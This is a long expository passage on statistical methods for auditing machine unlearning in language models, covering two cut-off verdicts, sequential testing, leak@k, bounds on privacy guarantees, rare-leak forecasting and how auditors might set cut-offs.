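Most unlearning tests, like TOFU's, put the burden of proof on showing that a model has kept what it should have forgotten. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* uses a screen of this kind and describes a model that passes as only "not demonstrably retaining" the material. Under the rule with two cut-offs, such a pass would be inconclusive unless the data also put the upper bound below the lower cut-off.

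Engineers use a similar arrangement to allow for measurement error. *Evaluation of measurement data: The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (JCGM 106, 2012) recommends guard bands for products with a specified limit. For example, if a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm thick and the gauge is accurate to within 0.02 mm, a buyer who wants to be confident in either decision accepts only readings up to 9.98 mm and rejects only readings above 10.02 mm. The guard bands are the ranges between the limit and these two cut-offs, and a reading inside them justifies neither accepting nor rejecting the shaft.

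Confidence bounds act as guard bands in an audit. To show that a model leaks more than 5% of the time, an auditor with 100 outputs needs to find leaks in 10% of them, so the guard band is 5 percentage points wide. With 3,000 outputs, 5.7% is enough. Drawing more outputs narrows the guard band but doesn't change the gap between the 1% and 5% cut-offs, so anyone defending three verdicts has to justify that gap separately.

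One argument for the gap is that it makes the audit feasible. An auditor with a single cut-off at 3% would need an enormous sample to judge a model that leaks at 2.99%. Feng and Stiller show the benefit in a more abstract setting, where they assume that either some prompt leaks with a probability clearly above the threshold or every prompt stays clearly below it. Under this assumption, ordinary sampling can confirm that a suspect prompt breaks the limit, with only a small chance of error. Without it, deciding whether even one prompt exceeds an exact threshold can require counting random outcomes on an infeasible scale. Nothing guarantees that a real model satisfies the assumption, so an auditor needs a verdict for models that fall in the gap.

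Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, also has three outcomes: accept, reject or continue. The tester fixes two rates of interest, such as 1% and 5%, and after each output computes how much better the higher rate explains the results so far. With S leaks in n outputs, this likelihood ratio is

R = 5^S · (0.95/0.99)^(n−S).

If the tester wants about a 5% chance of a wrong verdict at either leak rate, sampling stops with "vulnerable" when R reaches 19 and with "clean" when R falls to 1/19. Each leak multiplies R by five, and it takes about 39 clean outputs to undo that. Two leaks in the first two outputs raise R to 25, which ends the test with "vulnerable". If there are no leaks, the test ends with "clean" after 72 outputs.

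Wald's test needs far fewer than 299 outputs, but its clean verdict means less. The test limits the chance of clearing a model that leaks at 5% or more, and doesn't show that the rate is below 1%. Even for 72 clean outputs planned in advance, the ordinary upper bound is 4.1%. A model that leaks at a rate between 1% and 5% can also get either verdict, since the test eventually stops for every model. While the result is in Wald's middle zone, the auditor keeps sampling, and the verdict is inconclusive only if time or money runs out.

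Bhardwaj adapted Wald's test to AI agents because repeated runs are expensive. At $5 to $15 per run, 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reports that the test reduced the number of runs by 78% in experiments, although the paper's general discussion of costs gives a saving of about 50%. These figures come from one researcher's technical report on agents. They are some evidence that sequential testing can save a lot in unlearning audits too, but the size of the saving may differ.

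### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor with an inconclusive result will be tempted to draw more outputs until the verdict changes. Doing so invalidates the ordinary 95% bounds, which hold only if the number of outputs was fixed in advance.

A model that leaks at exactly 1% should not get a clean verdict, but an audit of 299 outputs clears it 5.0% of the time, and an audit of 1,000 outputs 2.9% of the time. If the auditor looks after 299 outputs and continues to 1,000 only if the first look doesn't give a clean verdict, the model gets two chances to pass, and the error rate rises to 7.0%. Each further look adds another chance. An auditor who recomputed the bound after every output and was willing to continue forever would be certain to clear the model eventually, because the running average would occasionally fall far enough below 1% for the model to pass under a fixed-sample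 bound.

Discarding batches that contain leaks is worse. If the auditor keeps drawing fresh batches of 299 outputs and reports only a batch with no leaks, the same model has a 40% chance of producing one in the first ten. An auditor who hopes to find a vulnerability can also bias the result by stopping when leaks happen to be unusually frequent.

A sequential design allows repeated looks at the results by accounting for them in advance. The simplest version divides the permitted error among the planned looks. With five looks and a total error of 5%, each look uses a 99% bound, and a clean verdict requires at least 459 clean outputs instead of 299. Wald's test needs no fixed schedule because its stopping limits account for a look after every output. Confidence sequences, which are newer, give bounds that stay valid whenever the auditor decides to stop, but these bounds are wider than ordinary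 ones at any given sample size.

Shortcuts are tempting because these corrections can reduce how much a procedure accepts. In *Certified by Abstention*, a procedure that tested a series of thresholds and divided the permitted error among them accepted 21% of the reasoning traces on average. The figure rose to 43% when the procedure instead started at the first threshold that passed and used the full permitted error at every step. But that starting point depended on the data, so the paper could not prove that the error rate stayed within the permitted limit. An unlearning auditor who picks the stopping point or the cut-offs after looking at the outputs has the same problem.

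### A refuge for auditor and developer

The main objection to a third verdict is that people will use it to protect themselves. An auditor who says "inconclusive" can't be wrong, and a developer who fears a fine can make the audit harder in the hope of getting that verdict.

Forensic scientists have argued about this for years. Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, and report an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result. In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014), Baldwin and colleagues asked 218 examiners to compare cartridge cases whose sources the researchers knew. Of the 2,178 comparisons between cases from different guns, examiners correctly reported 1,421 as eliminations, wrongly reported 22 as identifications and called 735 inconclusive.

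The error rate depends on how one counts the 735 inconclusive answers. Counting them as acceptable gives a false identification rate of 1.0%. Leaving them out, as the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology did in a 2016 report on forensic science, gives 1.5%. Counting them all as errors gives an error rate of 35%.

Dror and Scurich, in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* (2020), argued that "inconclusive" can be a mistake when the evidence is good enough for a decision. If studies never count it as one, examiners can lower their measured error rate by declining the hard comparisons. The opposing view is that an examiner who declines to decide has asserted nothing about the gun, so can't be wrong. That seems logically right, but it doesn't help a court that wants to know how reliable examiners are on difficult evidence.

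The distribution of inconclusive answers is more troubling than their total. Examiners called only 11 of 1,090 comparisons (1%) inconclusive when the cartridge cases came from the same gun, but 34% when they came from different guns. A suspect whose gun did not fire the shot was therefore much less likely to get a definite answer. Some of this may reflect laboratory policy, since some laboratories don't let examiners eliminate a gun whose general features match. But such a policy can itself let examiners use "inconclusive" to avoid the risk of a wrong answer.

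An unlearning auditor has less discretion than a firearms examiner, who judges each comparison by eye. Under the rule with two cut-offs, the count determines the verdict, but the auditor still decides how many outputs to draw and whether to declare a test invalid. A developer can also push an audit towards "inconclusive" by limiting the number of queries or withholding the model's parameters.

Decision theory explains why an inconclusive verdict is attractive. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies a framework by the computer scientist Yiyu Yao, in which a decision-maker accepts, rejects or defers depending on how much it would lose from each mistake. Derner's robot loses 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 2 for stopping to ask about one. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot acts only when it is at least 95% sure that the instruction is clear.

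Suppose an auditor assigns a loss of 20 to clearing a bad model, 5 to condemning a good one, and 2 to an inconclusive verdict. The auditor should then return an inconclusive verdict when the probability that the model is bad is between 10% and 60%. This probability is a degree of belief about the model, not its leakage probability. If the loss for an inconclusive verdict is 4 or more, that verdict is never the best choice. If the loss is zero, the auditor should return it unless completely certain, which is the behaviour that critics of a third verdict predict.

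### Giving "inconclusive" a cost

The first remedy is to attach default consequences to inconclusive results. In the economic model of Lin and colleagues, the operator skimped more on unlearning when half of the failed audits ended without a fine. Treating every inconclusive result as a failure would restore those fines, but it would also punish developers for a broken detector or a lazy auditor.

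The consequence of an inconclusive verdict should depend on its cause. If the developer restricted access, the audit can count as failed. If the auditor drew too few outputs or used a faulty detector, the auditor can complete the audit at their own expense. If the leakage rate lies between the cut-offs, the developer can be required to repeat the unlearning, since the audit has shown that the model leaks more than the lower cut-off allows.

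Under these defaults, every model is either cleared for deployment or not, so critics may object that the scheme has only two outcomes. The third verdict still determines who has to do what next, and it avoids publicly accusing a developer of a leak that nobody has demonstrated.

An audit's deadline should set both a date and a maximum number of outputs, so that "inconclusive" doesn't become permanent. With 3,000 outputs, the rule gives a verdict of "no vulnerability" in 92% of audits of a model with a 0.5% leak rate, and "vulnerability found" in more than 99% of audits of a model with a 7% leak rate. If the test was valid, an audit that is still inconclusive after 3,000 outputs probably concerns a model whose leak rate is near or between the cut-offs.

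If auditors published how often they return inconclusive verdicts, readers could spot those who do so too often. The expected rate can be calculated from the audit's design. With 1,000 outputs, a model that leaks at 0.1% should come out inconclusive in only 0.4% of audits. If an auditor returns that verdict on a fifth of such controls, something is wrong with either the testing or the auditor. Auditors should report separate rates for controls known to be clean and controls known to leak. In the firearms study, the combined rate of 23% hid separate rates of 1% and 34%.

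The final safeguard is a rule that an inconclusive result never counts as a pass. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) applies this rule to the same problem outside unlearning, in an audit of record systems. The audit checks whether a system treats two records as the same thing whenever its stated rules say they are. In one example, a system declares that a regulation remains the same as long as its content does, but issues a new identifier after every edit to the wording. A system fails if it wrongly separates even one pair of records. A "pass" requires that there is no such pair among the records examined, and the result is "indeterminate" if the auditor can't establish the facts needed for the comparison.

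Case treats an indeterminate result as if no examination had taken place, because privacy, security and trade secrets often keep auditors from seeing what they need. If reports grouped "indeterminate" with "pass", a system that nobody could examine would look as good as one that had met the standard. In unlearning audits, this means a developer who refuses access can't advertise the resulting "inconclusive" verdict as "no vulnerability found".

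A developer can still evade the rule by influencing what the auditor examines. Case shows that an operator can obtain a pass by disclosing a harmless use of a data field and omitting the use that would reveal the fault. The audit is correct for everything it examined, but the verdict reverses once someone discovers the omission. An unlearning developer could do the same by steering the auditor towards prompts on which the model behaves well. The worse an "inconclusive" verdict is for the developer, the stronger the incentive to do this, so the auditor, not the developer, should choose the prompts.

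## The case for reporting a measured bound instead of a verdict

Even a three-way verdict leaves out most of what an audit measured. Under cut-offs of 1% and 5%, a model that leaks in 6% of its outputs and one that leaks in 90% both get "vulnerability found", given enough outputs. A developer who reruns the unlearning and cuts the rate from 90% to 6% has removed most of the leakage, but the verdict stays the same. In a pass-or-fail scheme with a limit of 1%, models that leak at 0.9% and 1.1% get opposite labels, although they would leak about 90 and 110 times in 10,000 outputs.

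Instead of a verdict, the auditor can publish an estimate of the leakage with its bounds and let readers apply their own limits. No single pair of cut-offs suits both a studio that wants a cartoon character erased and a claimant whose settlement might appear in the output.

Bounds also show when a difference is too small to rely on. If one model leaks in 90 of 10,000 outputs, the 95% bounds on its leak rate are 0.75% and 1.07%. If another leaks in 110, they are 0.93% and 1.29%. The ranges overlap, so a reader can see that the audit has barely separated the two models. The rule with two cut-offs handles this case well, since both results are inconclusive under it, but it still gives leak rates of 6% and 90% the same verdict.

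### Bounds under random sampling

Scholten and colleagues draw many answers to each question and report bounds on how often, or how badly, the model leaks. If the detector returns only "leak" or "no leak", they use the exact binomial bound. For graded scores, such as the degree of word overlap with the correct answer, they bound the whole distribution. The chance that the next answer scores above x is at most

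(observed share of answers above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of answers and α is the permitted chance of error. With 1,024 answers and α = 1%, the added margin is 4.7 percentage points.

This bound holds for every value of x at once, so after the audit one reader can count an overlap of 50% as a leak, another can choose 80%, and both can rely on the result. But it is looser than the binomial bound for a threshold chosen in advance. If no answer scores above x, this bound is still 4.7%, while the binomial bound is 0.45%. Reducing the margin to 1% at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 answers, compared with 299 for the binomial bound.

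Scholten and colleagues also bound the average score and its standard deviation. Suppose every answer from one model has an overlap of 20%, while another model gives the full answer one time in five and otherwise nothing. Both average 0.2, but only the second model leaks the content, and its standard deviation is 0.4 rather than 0. For quick checks during development, they add twice the standard deviation to the average, which gives 0.2 and 1.0 here, but this score comes with no guarantee.

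They tested a language model that other researchers had altered to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked. With sampling, the 99% upper bound on the leakage probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions. These high bounds reflect observed leaks rather than a wide margin for sampling error, because a bound of 10% requires about 80 leaks in 1,024 answers. A single verdict on the model would also hide the other 62% of questions, for which the bound was 10% or less.

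### How leakage grows with repeated tries

A user who doesn't get the answer can ask again, and leak@k measures what this achieves. To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers to each question and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain a leak. If c of n answers leak, the share is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 leaks in 200 answers, the estimated chance of at least one leak in 64 tries is 54%. For graded scores, they repeat the calculation at every threshold between 0 and 1 and take the average. An auditor could instead draw a single batch of k answers and record the worst. That is also correct on average, but noisier.

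The estimate is quite stable. Across 25 evaluations of one unlearned model, leak@128 averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. But it has no bound, which matters most when the estimate is zero. If none of 200 answers to a question leaks, the estimated leak@128 for that question is 0. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a single answer leaks is 1.5%, and at that rate 128 answers would contain a leak 85% of the time.

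The table gives results for the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set. The detector was a language model that judged whether a response implied the correct answer. GradDiff, NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own.

| Model | Greedy decoding | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |
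| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | – | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| RULE with GradDiff | – | 0.1% | 4.1% |

For a single answer, greedy decoding gave unlearned models about the same average leakage as sampling, but it was much less reliable for individual questions. Under greedy decoding, NPO gave a safe answer to 81% of the questions, but 10.7% of its sampled answers to those questions leaked. For the other 19%, where the greedy answer leaked, only 62.4% of sampled answers did. These two errors almost cancelled out in the average.

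Repetition makes a much larger difference. Someone who asks NPO's model each question 128 times can expect a leak on 74.5% of them, about four times the greedy figure. But the retrained reference also rises, from 8.3% to 62.2%, without having seen the authors, presumably because many of the answers can be guessed. NPO's leak rate exceeds the reference's by about 11 percentage points under greedy decoding and 12 at 128 tries, and GradDiff's exceeds it by 21 both times. So greedy decoding badly understated how much a persistent user can extract from these models. It seems to have understated how much they retained by much less, although a gap in percentage points is a crude measure of retention.

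The results also show why one number may not be enough. At one try, LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO, but at 128 tries it leaks more often. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise each curve by its starting value L₁ and a growth rate γ, using the formula

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁) · k^(−γ).

With their fitted values, the formula gives 52% for LoUK and 54% for BLUR-NPO at 128 tries, which is the wrong order, so a summary number can lose information just as a verdict does.

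A published number can also become a target. RULE samples a model's answers, adds the leaking ones to the material to be forgotten and repeats the unlearning. On TOFU, it trained with the same questions and detector as the evaluation, so its 4.1% is not an independent result. On MUSE-News, the training questions did not overlap with the 100 evaluation questions, and the gain was smaller. The average word overlap with the correct answer, taking the worst of 128 answers to each question, was 94% for NPO, 79% for BLUR-NPO and 68% for RULE, which started from the BLUR-NPO model. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the shared questions may explain only part of the difference in gains.

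The third benchmark, WMDP, tests whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, here about biology. Under highly random sampling, leakage after unlearning with a method called RMU rose with the number of tries. Some rise is inevitable in a multiple-choice test, since eight random guesses among four options have a 90% chance of including the right one. The free-form answers are therefore better evidence, and they showed the same trend. With NPO, leakage stayed at 26% regardless of the number of tries, close to the 25% expected from a single guess. Its free-form answers were gibberish, so they got a perfect leakage score of 0. A leakage score therefore needs a usefulness score beside it, as TOFU's forget quality does.

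### Rejecting a claimed guarantee

Sarmasarkar and colleagues report a lower bound on ε for the unlearning procedure instead of a verdict. In the simplest version of their guessing test, a coin toss decides which of two batches of data the model learns and then unlearns.

Suppose the developer claims a guarantee with a given ε and δ = 0. Whichever batch the coin selects, the probability of any outcome must be within a factor of e^ε of its probability under the same retrained reference. The two cases must therefore be within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other, and the auditor can guess correctly with probability at most

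e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)).

For a claimed ε of 0.1, the auditor's chance of guessing correctly is at most 55%. If the auditor is right in 70 of 100 independent runs, a result that good has a probability of only about 0.2% under the claim, so the auditor rejects it. The auditor can then try larger values of ε until this probability reaches 5%, which happens at about 0.23. That value is the lower bound on ε. The real audits used up to 4,500 batches, let the auditor skip doubtful ones and averaged the number of correct guesses over several runs.

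The clearest rejection concerned a method based on the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the model's training loss. The proof of the method's formal guarantee assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could settle. Neural networks violate this assumption. On a small image classifier, the lower bound was 142.5, so the guarantee clearly does not hold for such models. Strictly speaking, the test's proof covers only guarantees with δ = 0, while many guarantees allow a small positive δ.

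A low lower bound doesn't confirm a guarantee, because every larger value of ε is also consistent with it. The auditor may have guessed badly. Gradient ascent, which pushes a model away from the data to be forgotten and has no formal guarantee, had a lower bound of 0.17 on text from Shakespeare and about 80 on images. The Shakespeare result alone might have made the method look very good.

Too few runs have the same effect. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried an older test that distinguishes two unlearned models, and with ten runs it returned a lower bound of 0 even when it made no mistakes.

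An audit's design can also limit how high a lower bound it can report. The researchers used six batches and 100 runs to audit model clipping, a method with a formal guarantee, at claimed values of ε up to 100,000. By their formula, 100 perfect runs would have given a lower bound of about 3.2, so this audit could never have contradicted a claim of ε = 4. The actual bounds were close to 0, so the auditor found very little, but that is weak support for any particular guarantee. In two simpler settings with a certified ε of 100, the better of two tests gave 2.3 in one and 11.1 in the other.

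### Ranges for an estimated forgetting rate

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that failed membership inference doesn't show that a model has forgotten anything. They instead estimate a forgetting rate, the share of supposedly forgotten records whose internal features in the model now resemble those of records outside the training set. Their method takes the features of known training records and of unseen records, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the features of the supposedly forgotten records. If the best match is 70% unseen and 30% training records, the forgetting rate is 70%.

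They use the bootstrap to show how uncertain this estimate is. They draw a new sample from the forgotten records, with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the rate, repeat this many times (200 in their timing tests) and report the 5th and 95th percentiles. A wide range means the estimate depends heavily on which records the auditor happened to have. In their tests on a dataset with ten classes, the estimates stabilized at around 200 records.

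The range doesn't reveal a bias that affects every resample equally. Sun and colleagues tested the method on fully retrained models, for which the correct rate is 100%, and the more accurate of their two versions returned between 90% and 94%. A narrow range around 92% would look precise but exclude the correct rate.

A retrained model can serve as a baseline where one exists. In one of the image tests, it scored 89.8%, while three approximate unlearning methods scored 76.3%, 63.0% and 32.5%. Compared with 89.8%, the best of the three looks better than its raw score suggests, but it is still clearly short of retraining.

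### Moving the cut-off to the reader

The main objection to publishing only a number is that somebody still has to decide whether to release the model or whether the developer has complied with the law. If an audit ends with "leak@128 is 55%", the reader has to supply the cut-off, and usually knows less about the test than the auditor does. A regulator who doesn't know that the retrained reference reached 62% might reasonably consider 55% terrible. The reader also chooses the limit after seeing the result, so a developer can announce a limit just above its own score.

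The harm from a leak rate of 0.5% depends on what leaks and how many people use the model, and a regulator or customer may know that better than the auditor. Defenders of reporting a bound therefore have a good argument for having someone other than the auditor set the limit, but it doesn't show that every reader should set one after the audit.

Another objection is that readers may trust a precise bound more than they should. "At most 0.45%" may describe only one question in one exact wording, even though it sounds like a property of the model. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply to fixed inputs and don't cover everything a user might type.

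Measured leakage also depends on the sampling settings. In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with repeated tries when they restricted the model to its most probable words, but rose steeply without that restriction. A developer could choose the restricted setting and publish a number that is accurate but very flattering.

An auditor who publishes a separate 99% bound for each of 400 questions should also expect up to four of them to be too low, without knowing which.

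But most of this applies to verdicts too. "No vulnerability" is even easier to quote without its scope than "at most 0.45% for these 400 questions, with these sampling settings". So the declared scope belongs next to the result, whether it is a number or a label.

### Publishing the number and the verdict

An auditor can publish both the verdict and the measured bound. A report might read "No vulnerability at cut-offs of 1% and 5%: 2 leaks in 1,000 outputs, 95% upper bound 0.63%". Whoever makes the decision gets a verdict based on cut-offs fixed before the test. A customer with a stricter limit of 0.5% can see that the audit hasn't shown that the model meets it. A developer who has cut leakage from 90% to 6% can show the improvement, even though the verdict is unchanged.

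The leak counts are more useful than the bound alone, because a reader can use them to compute a bound at any confidence level. With counts for each question, a reader could also see which question produces the most leaks and estimate leak@k. However, an attacker could use the same counts to find the questions that work. The auditor could give the full table to the regulator and publish only a summary.

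The number reported with a verdict has to be able to support it, as bounds on the leakage probability can. A lower bound on ε can refute a developer's guarantee, but even a very small one can't support a verdict of no vulnerability. Leak@k needs confidence bounds before it can support a verdict of either vulnerability found or no vulnerability, and a forgetting rate from SMI needs at least a correction for its bias.

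If an auditor publishes both the verdict and the bound, people can still quote only the one that suits them. A developer with an inconclusive result and an upper bound of 1.07% could advertise its model as "98.9% leak-free". The auditor can require, as a condition of the audit, that the developer quote the verdict, the bound and the scope together. With that condition, publishing both seems better than publishing either alone, and it adds almost no work, because the auditor needs the count to reach the verdict anyway.

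## Where the cut-offs come from

The 1% and 5% cut-offs used so far are round numbers without any justification. An auditor who has to defend a verdict needs a better basis for the cut-off, such as the harm that leaks would do, the consequences of a wrong verdict, the law, or what other researchers do. These can lead to very different cut-offs for the same model.

The CNIL gives the example of a model for insurers that could reveal a claimant's financial settlement. If the developer has unlearned her record and an auditor asks the altered model about her claim 3,000 times without finding a leak, the 95% upper bound on the leakage probability is just under 0.1%. The lower cut-off alone determines whether that bound is low enough to clear the model.

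### Tolerated leaks per query

The most direct way to set a cut-off is to start from expected harm. Someone decides how many leaks would be tolerable over some period and divides that number by how many relevant queries the model will answer in that time. One tolerated leak in a million queries gives a cut-off of 0.0001%. To show that a model stays below it, the auditor needs about three million clean outputs, a thousand times as many as in the example.

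The cut-off depends on which queries count as relevant. If insurers send the model a million queries a year but only 2,000 of them concern this woman's claim, one tolerated leak a year gives a cut-off of 0.05%, and about 6,000 clean outputs are enough. The tolerated harm is the same whether the auditor divides by 2,000 or by a million, but the test queries must match the denominator. Dividing by 2,000 requires testing with questions about her claim, while dividing by a million requires a fair sample of everything insurers ask. Dividing by 2,000 and then testing on ordinary queries would make almost any model look clean.

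A cut-off of one expected leak still makes a leak more likely than not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output will produce about one a day if it answers a million queries a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. That may be acceptable if the model was meant to unlearn a cartoon character, because the tenth unwanted picture does about as much damage as the first. It is harder to accept for a confidential settlement, because a single disclosure makes it known. To give the claimant a 95% chance of no leak in a million queries, the leakage probability must be below about one in 20 million, and a verdict of no vulnerability then requires about 58 million outputs without a leak.

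The same division can produce an upper cut-off. If the regulator would order the model off the market at ten leaks a year, dividing ten by a million gives a cut-off of 0.001%. A model between the two cut-offs leaks between one and ten times a year, so it needs repair but not withdrawal.

### Forecasting leaks too rare to sample

Drawing 58 million outputs for each person who asks for deletion is impractical. The alternative is to run a smaller test and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this for harmful instructions and power-seeking choices. It doesn't study unlearned content, but the problem has the same form.

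The forecast uses only the ten highest scores among the test queries. Each query's score is −ln(−ln p), where p is the measured value of what an unlearning audit would call its leakage probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, and the forecast extends that line to larger numbers of queries.

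Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each leak the secret with a probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% with a probability of at least 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line holds, it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability for the worst query is then 0.56% among 10,000 queries, 2.1% among 100,000 and 5.4% among a million. By this forecast, a model that looked nearly clean on 1,000 queries would reveal the secret about one time in twenty on the worst of a million.

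The forecasts were fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for harmful instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts of the worst query were too low, which is the more dangerous error for an auditor. They also predicted the chance of at least one bad output when each query is asked once, which is closer to the quantity used in the exposure calculation. Starting from 1,000 queries, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is a big error if the cut-off is one in a million, but a forecast 1,000 times the cut-off would still be informative.

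The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study users who adapt their queries to the model, as people trying to recover erased content do. Fitting only ten points also makes each forecast sensitive to which queries were in the test, and the experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude. A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), fine-tunes the model so that such forecasts are more accurate.

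Forecasting also needs nonzero leakage probabilities. Auditors who can see the probability the model gives to each word can directly compute the chance that it outputs an exact secret, however small that chance is. If they can see only the outputs and find no leaks, they have no data points to fit a line to.

Angell and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the copy and correct for the difference. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the copy as from the real model counts as a hundredth of a harmful answer. This technique, importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, the chance of seeing at least one such output would be about 5%. In an unlearning audit, the model from before unlearning might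 work well in place of the copy, since it leaks more. But the auditor needs access to the model's word probabilities, and leaks that the copy rarely produces can still be missed.

They also found that harmless rewording of a query can shift its risk by several orders of magnitude. This makes any very low cut-off less meaningful, because an auditor may establish through extensive testing that one question produces a leak less than once in a million tries, while a paraphrase produces a leak once in a thousand tries.

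*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare bad responses using only queries and responses. The method finds prompts that produce moderately bad responses, searches near those for prompts that produce worse ones, and multiplies the shares of prompts kept at each step. Three steps that each keep a tenth of the prompts give a probability of 0.1%. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to overlong and repetitive responses, which come in degrees. The search would have little to guide it toward a secret number, because a response usually either contains the number or doesn't. The prompts are also strings assembled from a mathematical distribution, unlike anything a user would type, and the paper warns against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

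None of these methods can replace the three million clean outputs, because a forecast lacks the guarantee of a binomial bound. They are more useful for deciding what to do with an inconclusive result. If the forecast is far above the cut-off, the auditor should look harder for a leak. If it is far below, a larger test is more likely to end in a verdict of no vulnerability.

### What each mistake costs

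Another approach bases the cut-offs on the loss from a wrong verdict. The engineer C. K. Chow derived the general rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Under his rule, a machine should decline to read a character whenever guessing has a higher expected loss than declining.

For an audit, let P be the auditor's probability that the model is bad. Suppose a false clean verdict costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and an inconclusive verdict costs 1. The expected costs are then

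- 100 · P for "no vulnerability",
- 10 · (1 − P) for "vulnerability found",
- 1 for "inconclusive".

Suppose the loss is 100 for a false clean verdict, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for an inconclusive verdict, and P is the probability that the model is vulnerable. The expected loss from a clean verdict is 100P, which is below 1 when P is under 1%, and the expected loss from a vulnerable verdict is 10(1 − P), which is below 1 when P is over 90%. So the auditor should call the model clean if P is below 1%, vulnerable if P is above 90%, and the audit inconclusive in between. In general, the lower cut-off is the loss for an inconclusive verdict divided by the loss for a false clean verdict. The upper cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the loss for an inconclusive verdict to the loss for a false alarm. If the other two losses stay the same, the inconclusive range disappears once the loss for an inconclusive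 verdict reaches about 9.1.

A missed vulnerability mostly harms the claimant and a false finding mostly harms the developer, so a developer might swap the 100 and the 10, which would move the limits to 10% and 99%. No set of weights is neutral, so a regulator would probably have to choose them.

The 1% and 90% cut-offs apply to P, the auditor's degree of belief. The 1% cut-off used throughout for the leakage rate is separate. To calculate P from a count of leaks, the auditor needs a prior, which describes how plausible each leakage rate was before the test. The simplest prior assumes that a good model never leaks and a bad one leaks at a known rate. The table shows how many clean outputs are needed to bring P below 1%.

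| Prior probability that the model is bad | Leakage rate of a bad model | Clean outputs needed | 95% upper bound at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 90 | 3.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 133 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 458 | 0.65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4,593 | 0.065% |

All four rows use the same costs and the same limit on P. The number of outputs depends much less on the prior probability than on the leakage rate that makes a model bad. Raising the prior from 50% to 90% adds 43 outputs, while lowering that leakage rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number of outputs by about 50.

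A prior can also cover every possible leakage rate. If the auditor initially treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible and then finds 3 leaks in 100 outputs, the probability that the rate is above 1% is 98%, but the probability that it is above 5% is only 25%. With an upper limit of 90% on P, the verdict is "vulnerability found" if a bad model is defined as one that leaks more than 1% of the time, and "inconclusive" if it is defined as one that leaks more than 5% of the time.

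So the cost-based rule can't supply a leakage cut-off by itself. It can replace the customary 95% as the level of confidence the auditor needs, but someone still has to decide what leak rate makes a model bad. The exposure calculation can provide that rate. If a bad model is one that leaks more than once in a million outputs, and all leak rates are equally plausible beforehand, the auditor needs about 4.6 million outputs without a leak to bring P, the probability that the model is bad, below 1%.

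A flat prior is an odd assumption about real models, though, because it implies that half of them leak more than half the time. A track record is better evidence: if 30 of the last 40 models altered with the same method leaked, 75% is a reasonable starting point. The developer will object that its model is different, and it may be right. Because both sides have an interest in the prior, it must be recorded before the test, along with the costs.

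### The privacy cost of further testing

An inconclusive verdict usually leads to more testing, which takes money and time. More testing can also reduce the privacy of people other than the one whose data the developer was supposed to delete. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, prove that the answers that reveal poor unlearning can also reveal who is still in the training set.

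They consider a developer who may carry out only part of the unlearning and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious. The auditor sees only the model's answers to queries, in the form of probabilities with some noise. Let α be the chance that the audit passes a developer who cheated, and α′ the chance that it fails an honest one. Let β be the auditor's advantage over guessing in telling whether a particular record is among the retained data. For models with a convex loss and a large training set, the result is

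β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′),

apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Here κ measures how closely the record's influence on the model lines up with that of the forgotten data, and how strong it is by comparison. If κ isn't zero, the auditor can't have both error rates near zero and learn nothing about the record.

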